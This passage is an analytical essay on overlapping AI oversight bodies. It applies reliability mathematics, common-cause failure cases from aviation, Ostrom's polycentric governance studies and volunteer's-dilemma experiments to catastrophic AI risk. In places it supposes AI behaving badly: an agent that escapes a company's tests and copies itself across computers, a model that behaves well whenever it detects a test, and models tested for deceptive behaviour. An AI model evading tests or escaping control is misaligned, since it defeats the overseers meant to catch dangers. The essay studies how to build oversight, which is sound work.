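| A second body also notices and assesses, and the two share what they find | 0.96² × 0.8 | 74% |
| Two bodies each do all three steps and share nothing | 1 − (1 − 0.8³)² | 76% |
| Two bodies each do all three steps, and either can take over from the other after any step | 0.96³ | 88% |

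Adding a second body that only notices problems helps least. Adding more such bodies would never raise the figure above 64%, because a single body would still have to assess and act. A regime that keeps adding observatories, panels and incident databases is in roughly this position.

The last two rows describe the same two bodies with the same abilities, and differ by twelve percentage points because of hand-over. Without hand-over, both chains break if the first body notices the danger but misjudges it, and the second would have judged it correctly but never notices it. With hand-over, the second body's assessors learn what the first body noticed. If hand-over works only half the time, the result is about 83%. An agreement to share information can therefore improve protection substantially, and it will usually cost less than a new institution.

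The third row resembles the arrangement for a released AI model in Europe, where only the EU's AI Office can order a remedy. Von Neumann's point about the last part applies here, because the chain can't be more reliable than the AI Office's action, however good the British and American institutes become.

In practice, steps are seldom equally reliable. If a step works with probability r, adding an independent second body that is just as good multiplies the success of the whole chain by 2 − r. This factor is 1.1 for a step that works 90% of the time and 1.6 for one that works 40% of the time, so the second body should go to the weakest step. Landau and Chisholm drew the same advice from engineering fault analysis, which they wanted public agencies to adopt. In this method, independent experts examine a system part by part, ask how each part could fail and what would follow, and add spares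 where a failure would be devastating.

It may be possible to improve the first body instead. A single body that completed each step 96% of the time would do as well as two 80% bodies with perfect hand-over. Washington's conservative railway was an example of this approach. Which approach is cheaper depends on the step. Hiring specialists at an existing laboratory would probably improve testing faster than founding a second one, but hiring cannot give an advisory institute the power to recall a model.

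### How backups fail together

All these figures assume that failures are independent. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer 2009) explains why that assumption tempts engineers. If one part fails with probability 0.0001 over some period, two independent parts both fail with probability 0.00000001. Multiplying gives engineers a figure far smaller than they could ever confirm in a laboratory, and aircraft regulators have accepted such figures as proof of safety. Three accidents show what the multiplication can leave out.

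On 24 June 1982, a British Airways 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean, and all four of its engines stopped within minutes. They restarted after the aircraft descended out of the ash, and the crew landed in Jakarta. A 747 can fly relatively safely on one engine, so four had seemed ample, but all four were taking in the same ash. The industry had considered a fourfold failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of one as an instrument fault. Officials who are sure that several agencies can't all have missed a danger may similarly dismiss evidence that they did.

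In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded. The aircraft had three hydraulic systems for steering, each with its own pumps and fluid reservoirs, and engine fragments cut through all three. The crew regained some control by varying the power of the two remaining engines, and some people on board survived.

In the third accident, the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up shortly after take-off on its first flight, in June 1996. Its guidance software had produced a number too large for the computer to handle, so the computer shut down and passed control to its backup. The backup was an identical machine running the same software, and it had already shut down for the same reason.

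These are all common-cause failures in the broad sense, but they need different remedies. *Redundancy Killers*, a 1998 paper on safety analysis, distinguishes failures that an outside event causes in both parts from those in which one part's failure causes the other to fail. The ash was an outside event. The exploding engine started a cascade, for which the usual remedy is to separate or shield the parts. Separating or shielding the two computers on Ariane 5 would not have saved it, because both had the same flaw from the beginning.

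Parts that engineers have kept separate can still fail together if the same people work on them. Downer describes a Lockheed L-1011 on which the same maintenance staff serviced all three engines and left the same oil seals out of each. Similarly, a contractor who tests AI models for several regulators could repeat the same mistake for each, even if the regulators never spoke to one another.

Adding parts can also create new dangers. Downer gives a deliberately exaggerated example in which each engine of an aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of failing on a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane. If the plane can fly on one engine, the chance of disaster with two engines is about 2.8%, counting both explosions and the loss of every engine. With four engines it rises to about 3.9%, because there are more engines to explode. A similar danger might arise in AI when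 bodies hold dangerous details, such as a working method for making a model help with a biological weapon. Each extra body that receives these details could leak them, so a backup assessor may need to work without copies of the most sensitive material.

A person or device also has to work out which part has failed, and may have no backup. In 1989 one engine failed on a British Midland 737, and the crew shut down the healthy one by mistake. If one institute calls a model dangerous and another calls it safe, someone has to decide which to believe, and that decision can also be wrong. Researchers in public management disagree about how such complications compare with the benefits of redundancy. *Redundancy in Disaster Response Systems* (2017) describes the existing theories as contradictory.

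### Cases that are hard for everyone

Two bodies that share no staff, equipment or information can still tend to miss the same dangers, because some dangers are harder to spot than others. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) sets out the mathematics, building on earlier models by Hughes for hardware and by Eckhardt and Lee for software.

One of his examples is an emergency cooling system with two pumps, either of which is enough. If the first pump fails to start, the conditions are probably harsh, so the second is also more likely to fail than on an ordinary day. Even if the pumps fail independently under any given conditions, their failures are not independent when conditions vary, because both pumps face the same conditions.

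Let q be the chance that a body misses a particular case, which varies from case to case. If two bodies find the same cases difficult to the same degree, then

chance that both miss = (average of q)² + variance of q.

The first term is the result under independence. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between cases. It can't be negative, so it can never make the result better.

Suppose two bodies each miss 20% of dangers. If all dangers are equally difficult to catch, the bodies jointly miss 4%. Now suppose half the dangers are easy to catch and half are hard, and each body misses 2% of the easy ones and 38% of the hard ones. Each still misses 20% overall, but they jointly miss 0.04% of the easy ones and 14.4% of the hard ones, an average of 7.2%. Each body's overall miss rate is the same in both situations, but almost twice as many dangers get past both bodies in the second.

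If the first body misses a case, there is a 95% chance that the case is hard, so the second body's chance of missing it rises from 20% to 36%. Adding a second body at every step of the three-step chain would therefore give about 80% success, rather than the 88% expected if the two bodies missed cases independently. This assumes that difficulty at one step is unrelated to difficulty at the next. If catastrophic dangers are mostly hard cases, which seems likely since they are new and rare, the 14.4% chance that both bodies miss a hard case is a better guide than the average across all cases.

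Engineers often use a cruder measure, the beta factor, which is the chance that when one part fails, a common cause has made the others fail too. Littlewood cites hardware data that put it between 0.07 and 0.4. As a rough illustration, if two bodies each miss 20% of dangers, they jointly miss about 4.9% with a beta factor of 0.07 and about 9.4% with 0.4. In the second case, a third body reduces the misses only to about 8.2%, and no number of further bodies would reduce them below 8%, the share due to the common cause. Hardware figures may not apply to regulators at all, but any common cause sets a minimum of this kind, so past a certain point money is better spent on removing the cause than on adding another body.

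Averages can also mislead about a particular set of bodies. In an experiment that Littlewood describes, Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of the same program written separately, and several versions shared faults. If an engineer had picked three versions to vote on each answer, an input that triggered a shared fault might have made none or all of them fail, depending on the versions picked. An analyst therefore has to examine the actual bodies, not just how regulators behave in general.

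### Forced diversity

If two bodies find different cases difficult, the outlook improves. Littlewood's formula for this situation is

chance that both miss = (average miss rate of A × average miss rate of B) + covariance.

The covariance is positive when the two bodies tend to find the same cases hard, and negative when the cases that are hard for one are easy for the other. Suppose body A misses 38% of one half of the cases and 2% of the other half, while body B misses 2% of the first half and 38% of the second. Each misses 20% overall, but the share missed by both is 0.38 × 0.02, or about 0.8%, in each half, compared with 4% if their misses were independent.

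Littlewood thought a negative covariance unlikely in practice, so 0.8% is best treated as the limit of what forced diversity could achieve with these numbers. His more useful result is that, other things being equal, two different designs do no worse than two random picks of the same design, and normally do better. But replacing a good second body with a weaker one for the sake of diversity could lose more than the diversity gains.

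Keeping teams apart produces some diversity, but Downer warns that people from the same profession tend to arrive at similar designs when given the same specification. The alternative is to require different methods, as software engineers do when they make teams use different programming languages. Experiments show that diverse designs are safer than identical ones, but not as safe as they would be if they were fully independent.

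Different designs can also share an assumption about normal conditions. If two firms build quite different engines but both plan for birds of up to four pounds, both engines will struggle with a twenty-pound swan. Similarly, if two AI institutes work from the same official list of risks, different tests will do little to catch a risk that is missing from the list.

Downer considers different inputs a further remedy. Aircraft can measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite, and naval navigators compare satellite positions with the bearings of landmarks. The inputs may still fail together, since a violent storm can upset more than one instrument. For AI, one body could test the model's behaviour while another looked for signs of trouble in police reports, hospital records and network traffic. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test would be hard to catch for every body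 that relies on behavioural tests, but detecting tests would not help it evade a body watching for break-ins.

### What AI bodies share

For the escaped agent, the AI Office and the British and American institutes would all learn of the event mainly from the developer. Suppose the developer reports such an event 70% of the time, and each body recognises a report as serious 80% of the time. One body then notices 56% of events, two notice 67% and three notice 69%. Further bodies of the same kind can't raise the figure above 70%. But if the third body were a national cybersecurity agency that learned of only 30% of such events, through its own contacts with hospitals, the three together would notice 77%. A body that misses most events but has its own source of information therefore adds about ten percentage points, compared with two for a better body that relies on the developer. These figures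 are also illustrative, but the body with its own source would still add more over a wide range of values.

Some shared sources are easy to document. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence first published in January 2025 and again in February 2026, has an advisory panel with nominees from about 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. Several bodies in the coverage table can therefore draw on the same review, and if its writers underrate a danger, the error could reach all of them. A good summary of the science is worth that risk, provided that nobody counts each body's agreement with the report as separate confirmation.

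Developers also share testers. In 2025 Apollo Research, a British organisation, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 for deceptive behaviour, and both companies described its findings in the documents they published with the models, so a weakness in its methods could affect the evidence on two of the leading developers. The British and American institutes have sometimes divided the work instead. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American centre had looked for security flaws in its ChatGPT agent, while the British institute had tested the agent's safeguards against biological misuse. Dividing the work probably checks for more problems than having both run the same tests, but neither was a backup for the other on those tasks.

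These examples show that sharing exists, and they don't show how often it makes bodies miss the same danger. Nobody appears to have estimated a beta factor for AI regulators. Until somebody does, an analyst can go through any two bodies that seem to back each other up and check the following:

1. **Information.** Trace each body's evidence to where it began. Two reports that both rest on one company's disclosure count as one source.
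2. **Methods.** Find out whether the bodies use the same test questions, software and thresholds for concern.
3. **People.** Look for contractors, advisers and reviewers who work for both.
4. **Assumptions.** Compare the lists of risks from which the bodies work, and ask what neither list includes.
5. **Money and law.** Ask whether one budget cut, court ruling or legal exemption would disable both. The AI Act's research exemption, for example, could stop both the AI Office and the national bodies that enforce the same Act.
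6. **Cascades.** Ask what the second body does when the first wrongly gives the all-clear. If it closes its own file, the first body's error has spread.
7. **Readiness.** Make the backup practise. The US aviation regulator criticised the rudder control of the Boeing 737 in 1995 because its reserve part did so little work that it could fail without anyone noticing.

The two bodies could also be tested directly by giving them the same set of realistic cases, some containing known hidden dangers, and counting the dangers that both miss. If each misses 20% of a thousand dangers, the expected number missed by both is about 40 under independence and about 72 under the example with easy and hard cases. A hundred dangers would be too few, because the expected numbers would be about four and seven, and chance alone could explain the difference.

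Such a test measures shared weaknesses only for the kinds of danger its designers thought to include, and before 1982 nobody would have included volcanic ash. For safety-critical systems, Littlewood advised making only conservative assumptions about redundancy when nobody has measured its effect. For a catastrophic AI risk, that means counting bodies that rely on the same source as one until there is evidence that they fail separately.

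## Checking whether the Ostroms' evidence for overlap applies to AI

The reliability formulas show how much a second body could add if overlapping bodies behave as the formulas assume. For evidence that they do, advocates of polycentric AI governance often cite Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for her work on how communities manage shared resources. Her findings hold up well for the places she studied, but they are harder to apply to catastrophic AI risk because failures in most of those places were small, frequent and easy to notice.

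### What the police studies measured

In the late 1960s and early 1970s, American commissions proposed merging police departments, in some cases cutting the number in a metropolitan area by up to 90%. In *Defining and Measuring Structural Variations in Interorganizational Arrangements*, Ostrom, Roger Parks and Gordon Whitaker quote a typical complaint that the country's 32,000 departments duplicated one another's work and still left large areas without modern police protection. They pointed out in *Evaluating the Organization of Service Delivery* (1976) that none of the major proposals cited empirical evidence.

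They drew a random sample of 80 metropolitan areas from the 200 that had fewer than 1.5 million people and lay within a single state. In 1974 and 1975 they interviewed officers at about 600 agencies in person and contacted several hundred more by telephone or post. Their summary report, *Policing Metropolitan America* (1977), counts 1,454 agencies that patrolled, controlled traffic or investigated burglaries and homicides. The count includes a state or federal agency once for each area where it worked. The number of agencies per area ranged from 2 to 91.

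The researchers then mapped who did what in each place. Some agencies alternated, as when a small town's police patrolled until midnight and the county sheriff took over until morning. Others coordinated, as when local officers supplied background on a murder and specialist detectives handled the evidence. The researchers counted duplication only where two agencies supplied the same service in the same place without alternating or coordinating. This definition is narrower than the one used so far, which counts two bodies with the same job as duplicates even if they take turns.

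By this measure, 42 of the 80 areas had no duplicated patrol, and only about a tenth had it in more than a third of their service zones. Duplicated homicide investigation was rarer. The researchers also did not find the gaps that critics had described, since some agency supplied each service in every part of every area. The study recorded whether a service was present, not how well the agency performed it.

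These results support having many agencies, but they don't show that redundancy prevented gaps. The agencies mostly divided the work. Where a small department did not investigate murders, a sheriff or state force did, and it already had legal authority over the wider area. No international body has equivalent authority over catastrophic AI risk.

The best evidence of backup in the police studies concerns emergencies. Of the local patrol agencies, 86% sent help outside their own territory and 91% received it. Half of the agencies that did both belonged to no formal mutual-aid agreement, while a quarter of those that did neither belonged to one. Some of the agencies that did neither may have had no emergency, but membership of an agreement was a poor guide to who helped whom. Des Moines and Madison also set up squads of detectives from several jurisdictions, who trained together regularly and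 could go wherever a major case occurred. AI institutes could set up similar joint teams for serious incidents more easily than they could merge.

In earlier work, Ostrom and colleagues had also found that small and medium-sized police departments performed as well as large ones or better. They compared similar neighbourhoods in Indianapolis, Chicago and St Louis, and other researchers repeated the comparisons in Grand Rapids and Nashville. No large centralised department did better across a range of measures. When Ostrom and Parks later analysed efficiency in the 80 areas, the most efficient agencies got more from their resources where there were many agencies. But radio communications and crime laboratories were more efficient where there were few providers. AI testing resembles a crime laboratory more than a patrol, so the police evidence does not suggest that having many testing institutes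 would be more efficient, though an extra institute might still catch errors.

The evidence has other limits. At 10 p.m., small departments typically had one officer on the street for fewer than 2,400 residents, while the largest had one for more than 4,200. But Ostrom and colleagues warned that this did not prove small departments protected people better. The sample also left out metropolitan areas that crossed state lines, which would have been the closest match to an international problem.

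The later history of policing is less favourable. *Re-evaluating community policing in a polycentric system* (Boettke, Lemke and Palagashvili, 2015) reconsiders the community policing that Ostrom's fieldwork had supported. According to later studies, it was generally ineffective once it spread widely. Boettke and colleagues blame strategic behaviour between federal, state and local agencies. If they are right, a larger body meant to support smaller ones can also make them work worse.

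### Ostrom's argument for redundancy

Ostrom made her own case for redundancy in her work on common-pool resources, such as fisheries and forests, which people can deplete and which are hard to keep people out of. Her argument in *Polycentricity, Complexity, and the Commons* starts from the difficulty of choosing good rules. Users and officials can combine rules in so many ways that nobody can work out the best set in advance, so every change is an experiment that may fail.

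She imagined a coast with several fisheries, where any rule change has a one-in-ten chance of failing. If one agency regulates the whole coast, a failed change affects all of it. If three independent authorities each regulate a part, the chance that all three fail together is one in a thousand. (The essay gives one in a hundred, which is the figure for two authorities.) Splitting authority therefore leaves the average amount of failure the same but makes failure along the whole coast much less likely.

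In this example no authority does another's job. Ostrom introduces backup only when she adds authorities of different sizes with overlapping territories, so that "when small systems fail, there are larger systems to call upon—and vice versa". Her two main cases illustrate both directions.

In Maine, groups of lobster fishers known as harbor gangs controlled who could fish from each harbor and punished intruders by destroying their traps. State law protected breeding lobsters. In the late 1920s stocks were very low and many fishers were breaking the rules, so the state intervened, in part by threatening to close the fishery. Compliance and stocks had largely recovered by the late 1930s. The larger body rescued the smaller ones, but the recovery took about a decade.

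In Washington State, state and federal agencies had managed Pacific salmon in broad groups of species and paid little attention to the rivers where the fish breed. A court ruling in the mid-1970s confirmed that Indian tribes had treaty rights to half the fish passing through their usual fishing areas. The state then had to manage the fishery jointly with 21 tribes, who concentrated on particular stocks that the larger agencies had neglected. State involvement also made it safer for each group to limit its catch, because the others had to do so too.

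Ostrom acknowledged that leaving everything to local groups has limits. Some groups never organise, some choose rules that fail, and some lack scientific knowledge. When a resource extends beyond a group's control, the group may be unable to stop outsiders from using it and so have no reason to limit its own use. This last problem is the closest to AI, where a country that restricts its own developers can't restrict those elsewhere.

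### Her approach to climate change

Greenhouse gases are a global common-pool problem, so Ostrom's work on them should be a better guide to AI than her work on lobsters. In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009), a background paper for the World Bank, she argued against waiting for a global treaty. She thought that a policy adopted only at the global level would not create enough trust among citizens and firms, and that leaving the problem to a single governmental unit would encourage free-riding. She thought the main advantage of having many centres was that they could try different methods and compare the costs and benefits, provided that information networks and monitoring linked them.

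She also discussed the drawbacks. Emissions can "leak" when a firm moves production to a place with weaker rules. Policies may conflict, certifiers may approve reductions that never took place, firms may exploit the details of a scheme, and some countries may benefit from others' efforts without contributing. Each has a counterpart in AI. For example, a developer could train its model in a more permissive country or choose the most lenient assessor.

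But partial success helps less in preventing AI misuse than in limiting climate change. If half the world's cities cut their emissions, the planet warms less than it otherwise would, and those cities may get cleaner air and lower fuel bills straight away. A group determined to make a biological weapon may still find a model to help it if only half the world's developers prevent theirs from doing so. Partial success is still useful here, because the remaining models may be weaker or harder to obtain.

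Cities, states and countries have tried many climate policies since 2009, but global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are higher than they were then. Emissions might have risen further without those policies, so the increase doesn't refute Ostrom, but the record gives no reason to be confident that many centres will solve a global problem in time.

McGinnis (2016) asks in *Polycentricity in Global Governance* whether there are compelling reasons to adopt polycentric government for the whole world. The question is fair, since governments often end up with many international bodies only because they could not agree on one.

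### What separates a working system from fragmentation

Keith Carlisle and Rebecca Gruby synthesised the theory of polycentric resource management in 2019. They kept close to the 1961 definition of a polycentric system, but also listed conditions that help such a system work. The centres should operate at different levels, have authority that matches the boundaries of the problem, and use a variety of rules and methods. They also need general rules that apply to all of them, links through which they can deliberate and learn, and ways to hold each other to account and settle conflicts. An arrangement can meet the definition and still lack most of these conditions.

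Research on water gives some support to the distinction. In a 2014 study, Claudia Pahl-Wostl and Christian Knieper compared river basins and found that, where power was dispersed, basins whose governing bodies coordinated generally adapted better to climate change than those whose bodies did not. A comparison like this can't rule out that countries with capable governments have both better coordination and better adaptation, but it does suggest that the number of bodies alone is a poor predictor of adaptation.

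Tiffany Morrison's 2017 study of Great Barrier Reef management concluded that a stable structure can coexist with declining effectiveness, and that growing complexity can hide the decline. Between 1975 and 2011, the reef's management developed into a dense and stable set of bodies that dealt with threats at sea, on land and from the global climate. From 2005, however, outside pressures and deliberate political changes began to affect how well it worked. An analyst who assessed the reef's protection by counting the bodies and the links between them would have missed the decline.

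### Comparing the conditions with catastrophic AI risk

Ostrom's fishers learned quickly whether their rules worked, because they saw the size of their catch. Catastrophes are too rare to provide such quick feedback. Suppose one AI regime has a 1% chance each year of letting a catastrophe through and another has a 0.5% chance. The first has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, and the second 95%, so ten years without a catastrophe would be almost no help in telling which is safer. Near misses, such as an agent that escapes and does little damage, happen more often and can supply some of the missing feedback, but only if developers report them and the bodies agree on what to count.

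The people who depended on the resources Ostrom studied also had a strong reason to watch them. When Maine's fishers found a trap in the wrong place, they tied a rope on it as a warning, and if the owner ignored the warning, they might destroy the traps. People in other jobs can sometimes observe AI, such as hospital staff when an agent has entered the hospital's computers. But members of the public cannot notice that an unreleased model could help to design a pathogen. *The Digital Gorilla* cites an MIT mapping project which found that regulators concentrate on the later stages of an AI system's life, when it is already in use. Overlap at those stages does not protect against a danger that begins during training.

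Ostrom's coastal example also depends on the damage staying local. Suppose three countries each regulate their own developers, and each has a one-in-ten chance of letting through a model that helps someone start a pandemic. One failure is enough to cause a pandemic, and the chance of at least one is 27% (1 − 0.9³), even though the chance that all three fail is one in a thousand, as on the coast. A single regulator covering all the developers, with the same one-in-ten chance of failing, would lower the risk to 10%. Dividing the world among regulators can therefore increase a catastrophic risk even when their failures are independent.

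The result reverses if all three regulators check every model and any one of them can stop it. A dangerous model then gets through only if all three miss it, which happens one time in a thousand. So an analyst should ask whether the regulators examine the same models or do similar work in different territories. The power to stop a model matters just as much. The EU can withdraw a model from its own market, but people elsewhere could keep using it.

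American police forces had shared rules that AI bodies lack. By 1974, 41 of the 50 states had laws that let officers from other states cross the border in pursuit of a suspect. Under the most common version, an officer chasing a suspected felon had the same power of arrest as the local police. If an AI agent moves from computers in Germany to computers in Indonesia, no AI body has a comparable right to follow it. Each country's authorities would have to request help, and the agent could copy itself many times while they waited.

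Courts were also available to settle disputes. One ruling forced Washington State to share management of its salmon. EU courts can similarly rule on disputes between the Commission and a member state. But the United States and China have no such court for a disagreement about a dangerous model, and neither accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

Ostrom's evidence applies best to bodies within one legal system that deal with fairly common harms, such as faulty medical software or biased loan decisions. Federal and state regulators in the United States resemble her cases, as do the EU's AI Office and national authorities. Overlapping bodies may still be useful for a rare event with worldwide effects, but her studies provide little evidence of this.

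### Recent AI papers that cite Ostrom

Writers on AI governance have mostly borrowed Ostrom's conclusion without testing it on AI. In the water and fisheries cases that *Aiming for AI Interoperability* cites, users could see many of the failures themselves. *The Digital Gorilla*, which argues that overlap adds resilience, describes its own arguments as largely conceptual. It also assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy and leaves other political systems for separate study. That limit is reasonable for a proposal about checks and balances in American or European law, but it leaves the paper with no support for relying on overlap between, say, American and Chinese bodies.

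### The objection from rival blocs

*High vs. Low AGI*, by Antonio Max, argues that some of the most powerful AI will develop where there is no real overlap. Max thinks the idea of a regime complex describes commercial AI reasonably well, because regulators, engineers and auditors meet to discuss specific products and share some basic commitments. But in strategic AI, he argues, NATO and China lack the shared norms, openness and means of verification that cooperation would need.

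The objection is convincing for military systems, where it would be a mistake to count an American agency and a Chinese agency as each other's backup. Both may have staff who look for dangerous behaviour in AI, but neither can inspect the other country's weapons. If one did discover a flaw in the other's system, it might keep the flaw secret to exploit it.

It is weaker when applied to AI as a whole. An agent that escapes during a company's tests, or a chatbot that helps with a biological weapon, may well come from a commercial developer, whose models several bodies can examine. Max also accepts that military programmes draw on commercial research. A safeguard built into commercial models might therefore reach some military ones, although a military developer could remove it.

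Another reply is that rivals can cooperate on one problem while they compete on others. Max's example is trade and energy between the EU and Russia, which continued after relations broke down in 2014. That example is weaker now, because the EU gave up most of its Russian pipeline gas after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The Cold War is a better example. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link in 1963 and agreed in 1972 on rules to prevent incidents between their ships and aircraft at sea. Both gained from avoiding an accidental war, just as cities around Los Angeles gained from helping one another with fires.

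Under such an agreement, one bloc could warn the other when an AI system escapes. The agreement would not let either side test the other's military models or order changes to them. A second check on those models would have to come from within the same country or alliance, for example from inspectors outside the military chain of command.

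## Predicting whether each body will leave the work to another

The calculation of what a second body adds assumed that each body works as hard as it would alone. That depends largely on what it expects the others to do. Economists have tested game theory's prediction in laboratory experiments with money at stake, and psychologists have studied the same question in staged and real emergencies. In most of these studies, each person is less likely to act when others could act instead. The job often still gets done because there are more people to do it.

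### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann 1985) provides the standard model. Suppose N bodies know of a danger that any one of them can remove. If at least one acts, they all get a benefit v. Each body that acts also bears a burden c, which is smaller than v. For a government, the benefit might be that its citizens escape a catastrophe, and the burden might be staff time, legal risk or a quarrel with the developer. The bodies decide at the same time and can't consult one another.

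A sole body always acts, since v − c is better than nothing. When there are several, each would prefer another to do the work. Suppose they all reason alike, so that each stays idle with the same probability q. A body that acts gets v − c for certain. A body that waits gets v unless all N − 1 others stay idle too, so on average it gets v(1 − q^(N−1)). If acting paid better, every body would act, and each would then do better to wait. If waiting paid better, none would act, and each would then do better to act. Their behaviour is stable only when the two choices are worth the same, which happens when

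q = (c/v)^(1/(N−1)).

The danger goes unaddressed if all N bodies stay idle, so

chance that nobody acts = q^N = (c/v)^(N/(N−1)).

Game theorists call this the symmetric mixed equilibrium. The table shows its predictions when the burden of acting is a fifth of the benefit. The last column is based on one different assumption, explained below.

| Bodies | Chance that each acts | Chance that nobody acts | Chance that nobody acts if the bodies divide the blame |
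|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 16% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% | 46% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% | 100% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 100% |
| Very many | Almost 0% | Nearly 20% | 100% |

In this model, a second body makes things slightly worse, and further bodies make them worse still. The result depends heavily on cost. If acting costs 80% of the benefit, a sole body still acts, but two bodies both stay idle 64% of the time. The bodies also gain nothing by waiting, since each ends up with v − c on average, the same as if it had done the work itself.

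In Diekmann's model, each body gets the full benefit, however many share it. This assumption fits a government that fears a catastrophe, because the deaths of its citizens are no less bad if other countries suffer too. It is less suited to an agency that fears an inquiry, because several agencies can split the blame for a miss. If v is the total blame and the agencies divide it equally, each can avoid only v/N by acting, so c/v in the formula becomes Nc/v. Two agencies then both stay idle 16% of the time, and three all stay idle 46% of the time. With five, each agency's share of the blame equals the cost of acting, so none has any reason to act. Real inquiries seldom divide blame so evenly, but an analyst should find out whether an agency's stake in the outcome shrinks as others join.

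The game also has equilibria in which one body is certain to act and the rest do nothing. If the body that acts stopped, it would lose v − c, and if another joined in, it would lose c and gain nothing. In each of these equilibria, the danger is always addressed and only one body incurs c. There are N of them, one for each body, and the difficulty is settling on one. Diekmann concluded that there is a definite answer to what a rational player should do only if the players can communicate freely. A law that names a lead body would also settle which body acts.

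Knowing that some bodies will stay out also helps. If everyone knows that three of five bodies won't act, the other two are playing a two-body game, and the chance that nobody acts falls from 13% to 4%. A body that doesn't intend to deal with a risk can therefore improve coverage by saying so.

### How people play the game

People volunteer more than the equilibrium predicts, especially in large groups. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play the game once for money. One volunteer was enough to earn everyone in the group €10, and volunteering cost €5 or €8. In groups of three, the model predicts a volunteer in 65% of groups at the lower cost and 28% at the higher, and the actual rates were 67% and 41%. In groups of 15, the predictions are 52% and 21%, but all twelve groups had a volunteer, as did the four groups of 39 or more.

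That perfect record was partly luck. At the higher cost, only 11% of the people in groups of 15 volunteered, and at that rate about 83% of such groups would have at least one volunteer, which is still four times the predicted share.

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found a similar pattern over repeated rounds in groups of up to 12. Each person volunteered less often as the group grew, as the model predicts, but groups with no volunteer also became rarer, contrary to the model. They explain this by saying that people don't calculate perfectly and have private reasons for what they do. In a group of 12, somebody is likely to volunteer through a misjudgement or a whim, and one volunteer is enough. This effect offers little protection where few bodies can do the task. For example, a dozen organisations might warn of a dangerous model,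 but only one AI body can order its withdrawal from the European market.

Groups that get the job done may still take longer to start. Campos-Mercade (2020), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, assigned 80 people in Copenhagen to be victims or bystanders. Each victim began with 20 points and lost one every second until a bystander gave up 4 points to stop the loss. Each bystander chose in advance how long to wait before doing so if nobody else had.

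| Bystanders | Each chose to help at once | Each chose never to help | Victims whom somebody helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 18% | 29% | 93% |
| 4 | 11% | 35% | 98% |

Most of the change came from people who were still willing to help but held back, hoping someone else would. This looks more like calculation than indifference. Larger groups nearly always helped in the end, because they were unlikely to consist entirely of the roughly 30% of people who never helped. But a lone bystander helped the victim immediately in 61% of cases, while groups of two or four did so in only 34%. Kopányi-Peuker describes another experiment in which groups of three had two minutes to find a volunteer. About 84% succeeded, two-thirds of them in the last moments.

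For a slow-moving harm, such as a biased hiring tool, a group of bodies that almost always acts, even if late, is better than a single body that fails to act a quarter of the time. An escaped AI agent may copy itself to other computers within minutes, so the chance of immediate action may matter more than the chance of eventual action.

### When one body does better than several

In the original model a sole body always acts, which is unrealistic. It may have too few staff, or its minister may want to please the developer. Campos-Mercade allowed for this in a companion paper, *When are groups less moral than individuals?* (2020). Some players would act if they were alone and others never would, and each player knows how common the willing ones are. Let w be the chance that a given body is willing. A sole body then acts with probability w. In a group, willing bodies hold back more as they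 expect more willing partners, and the chance that somebody acts can't rise above

1 − (c/v)^(N/(N−1)).

A sole body does better than the group only if w is above this limit. If acting costs a fifth of the benefit, the limit is 96% for two bodies, 91% for three and 87% for five.

In the earlier calculations, each body completes a step 80% of the time. If its failures come from unwillingness, the model predicts that at least one of two such bodies will act 96% of the time, the same as if each ignored the other, because each doubts its partner enough to do its own work. But if the burden of acting is half the benefit, at least one of the two will act at most 75% of the time, which is less often than either would alone. A second body is therefore safest to add where the first is unreliable and the burden of acting is small.

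An experiment in Hamburg with 378 people supports the idea that confidence in others reduces effort. A player with €10 could pay €3 so that somebody with nothing would receive €5, and one payer was enough. Campos-Mercade first recorded who paid when nobody else could. Those who paid then learned how many people in the pool of possible partners had also paid when alone, and joined new groups. With one partner, 69% of them paid if most of the pool had refused, and 52% if most had paid. With two partners, the figures were 60% and 40%. When they were again the only possible payer, about 85% paid in either case.

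A body with an excellent reputation may weaken the ones that overlap with it. If officials elsewhere regard the British institute as the best in the world at testing for biological misuse, they have a reason to spend their own budgets on something else.

Campos-Mercade also reviewed 80 published studies of people who might help a stranger. A lone person was more likely to help than a group in 32 of them and less likely in 48. Lone people began to do better than groups at the point where they helped about 80% of the time. Campos-Mercade acknowledges that chance exaggerates this pattern, because a study whose lone participants happened to be unusually helpful will also show a large advantage for being alone. The Hamburg experiment avoids the problem by measuring willingness and group behaviour with separate decisions.

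Some people want to be the one who acts. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, sorted players by whether they volunteered at the first possible moment, waited until the last or refused even when nobody else could help. When helping cost $1, 22% were eager to go first, and this rose to 36% when the organisers announced donors' names at the end. When helping cost $4, the same publicity raised the share only from 15% to 19%. Public credit may attract bodies to cheap, visible work, such as publishing a warning, but do less to persuade them to take a developer to court.

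The burden of acting can also fall when several bodies act together. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies*, a 2025 paper in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, models this case and finds that adding players can then make action more likely if the burden is low enough to begin with. Joint tests by AI institutes fit this version better than Diekmann's, since the institutes can share software and computing power. Decisions to restrict a model fit it less well, because each authority has to defend its own order.

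### Bystanders in real and staged emergencies

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) let each participant overhear what sounded like someone having an epileptic seizure. Participants believed either that they alone could hear it or that one or four unseen others could too. Of those who believed they were alone, 85% went for help, compared with 62% of those who believed one other person could hear and 31% of those who believed four others could. These percentages come from a secondary account, Info Nexus' *What Is the Bystander Effect*, which misstates the numbers of other bystanders.

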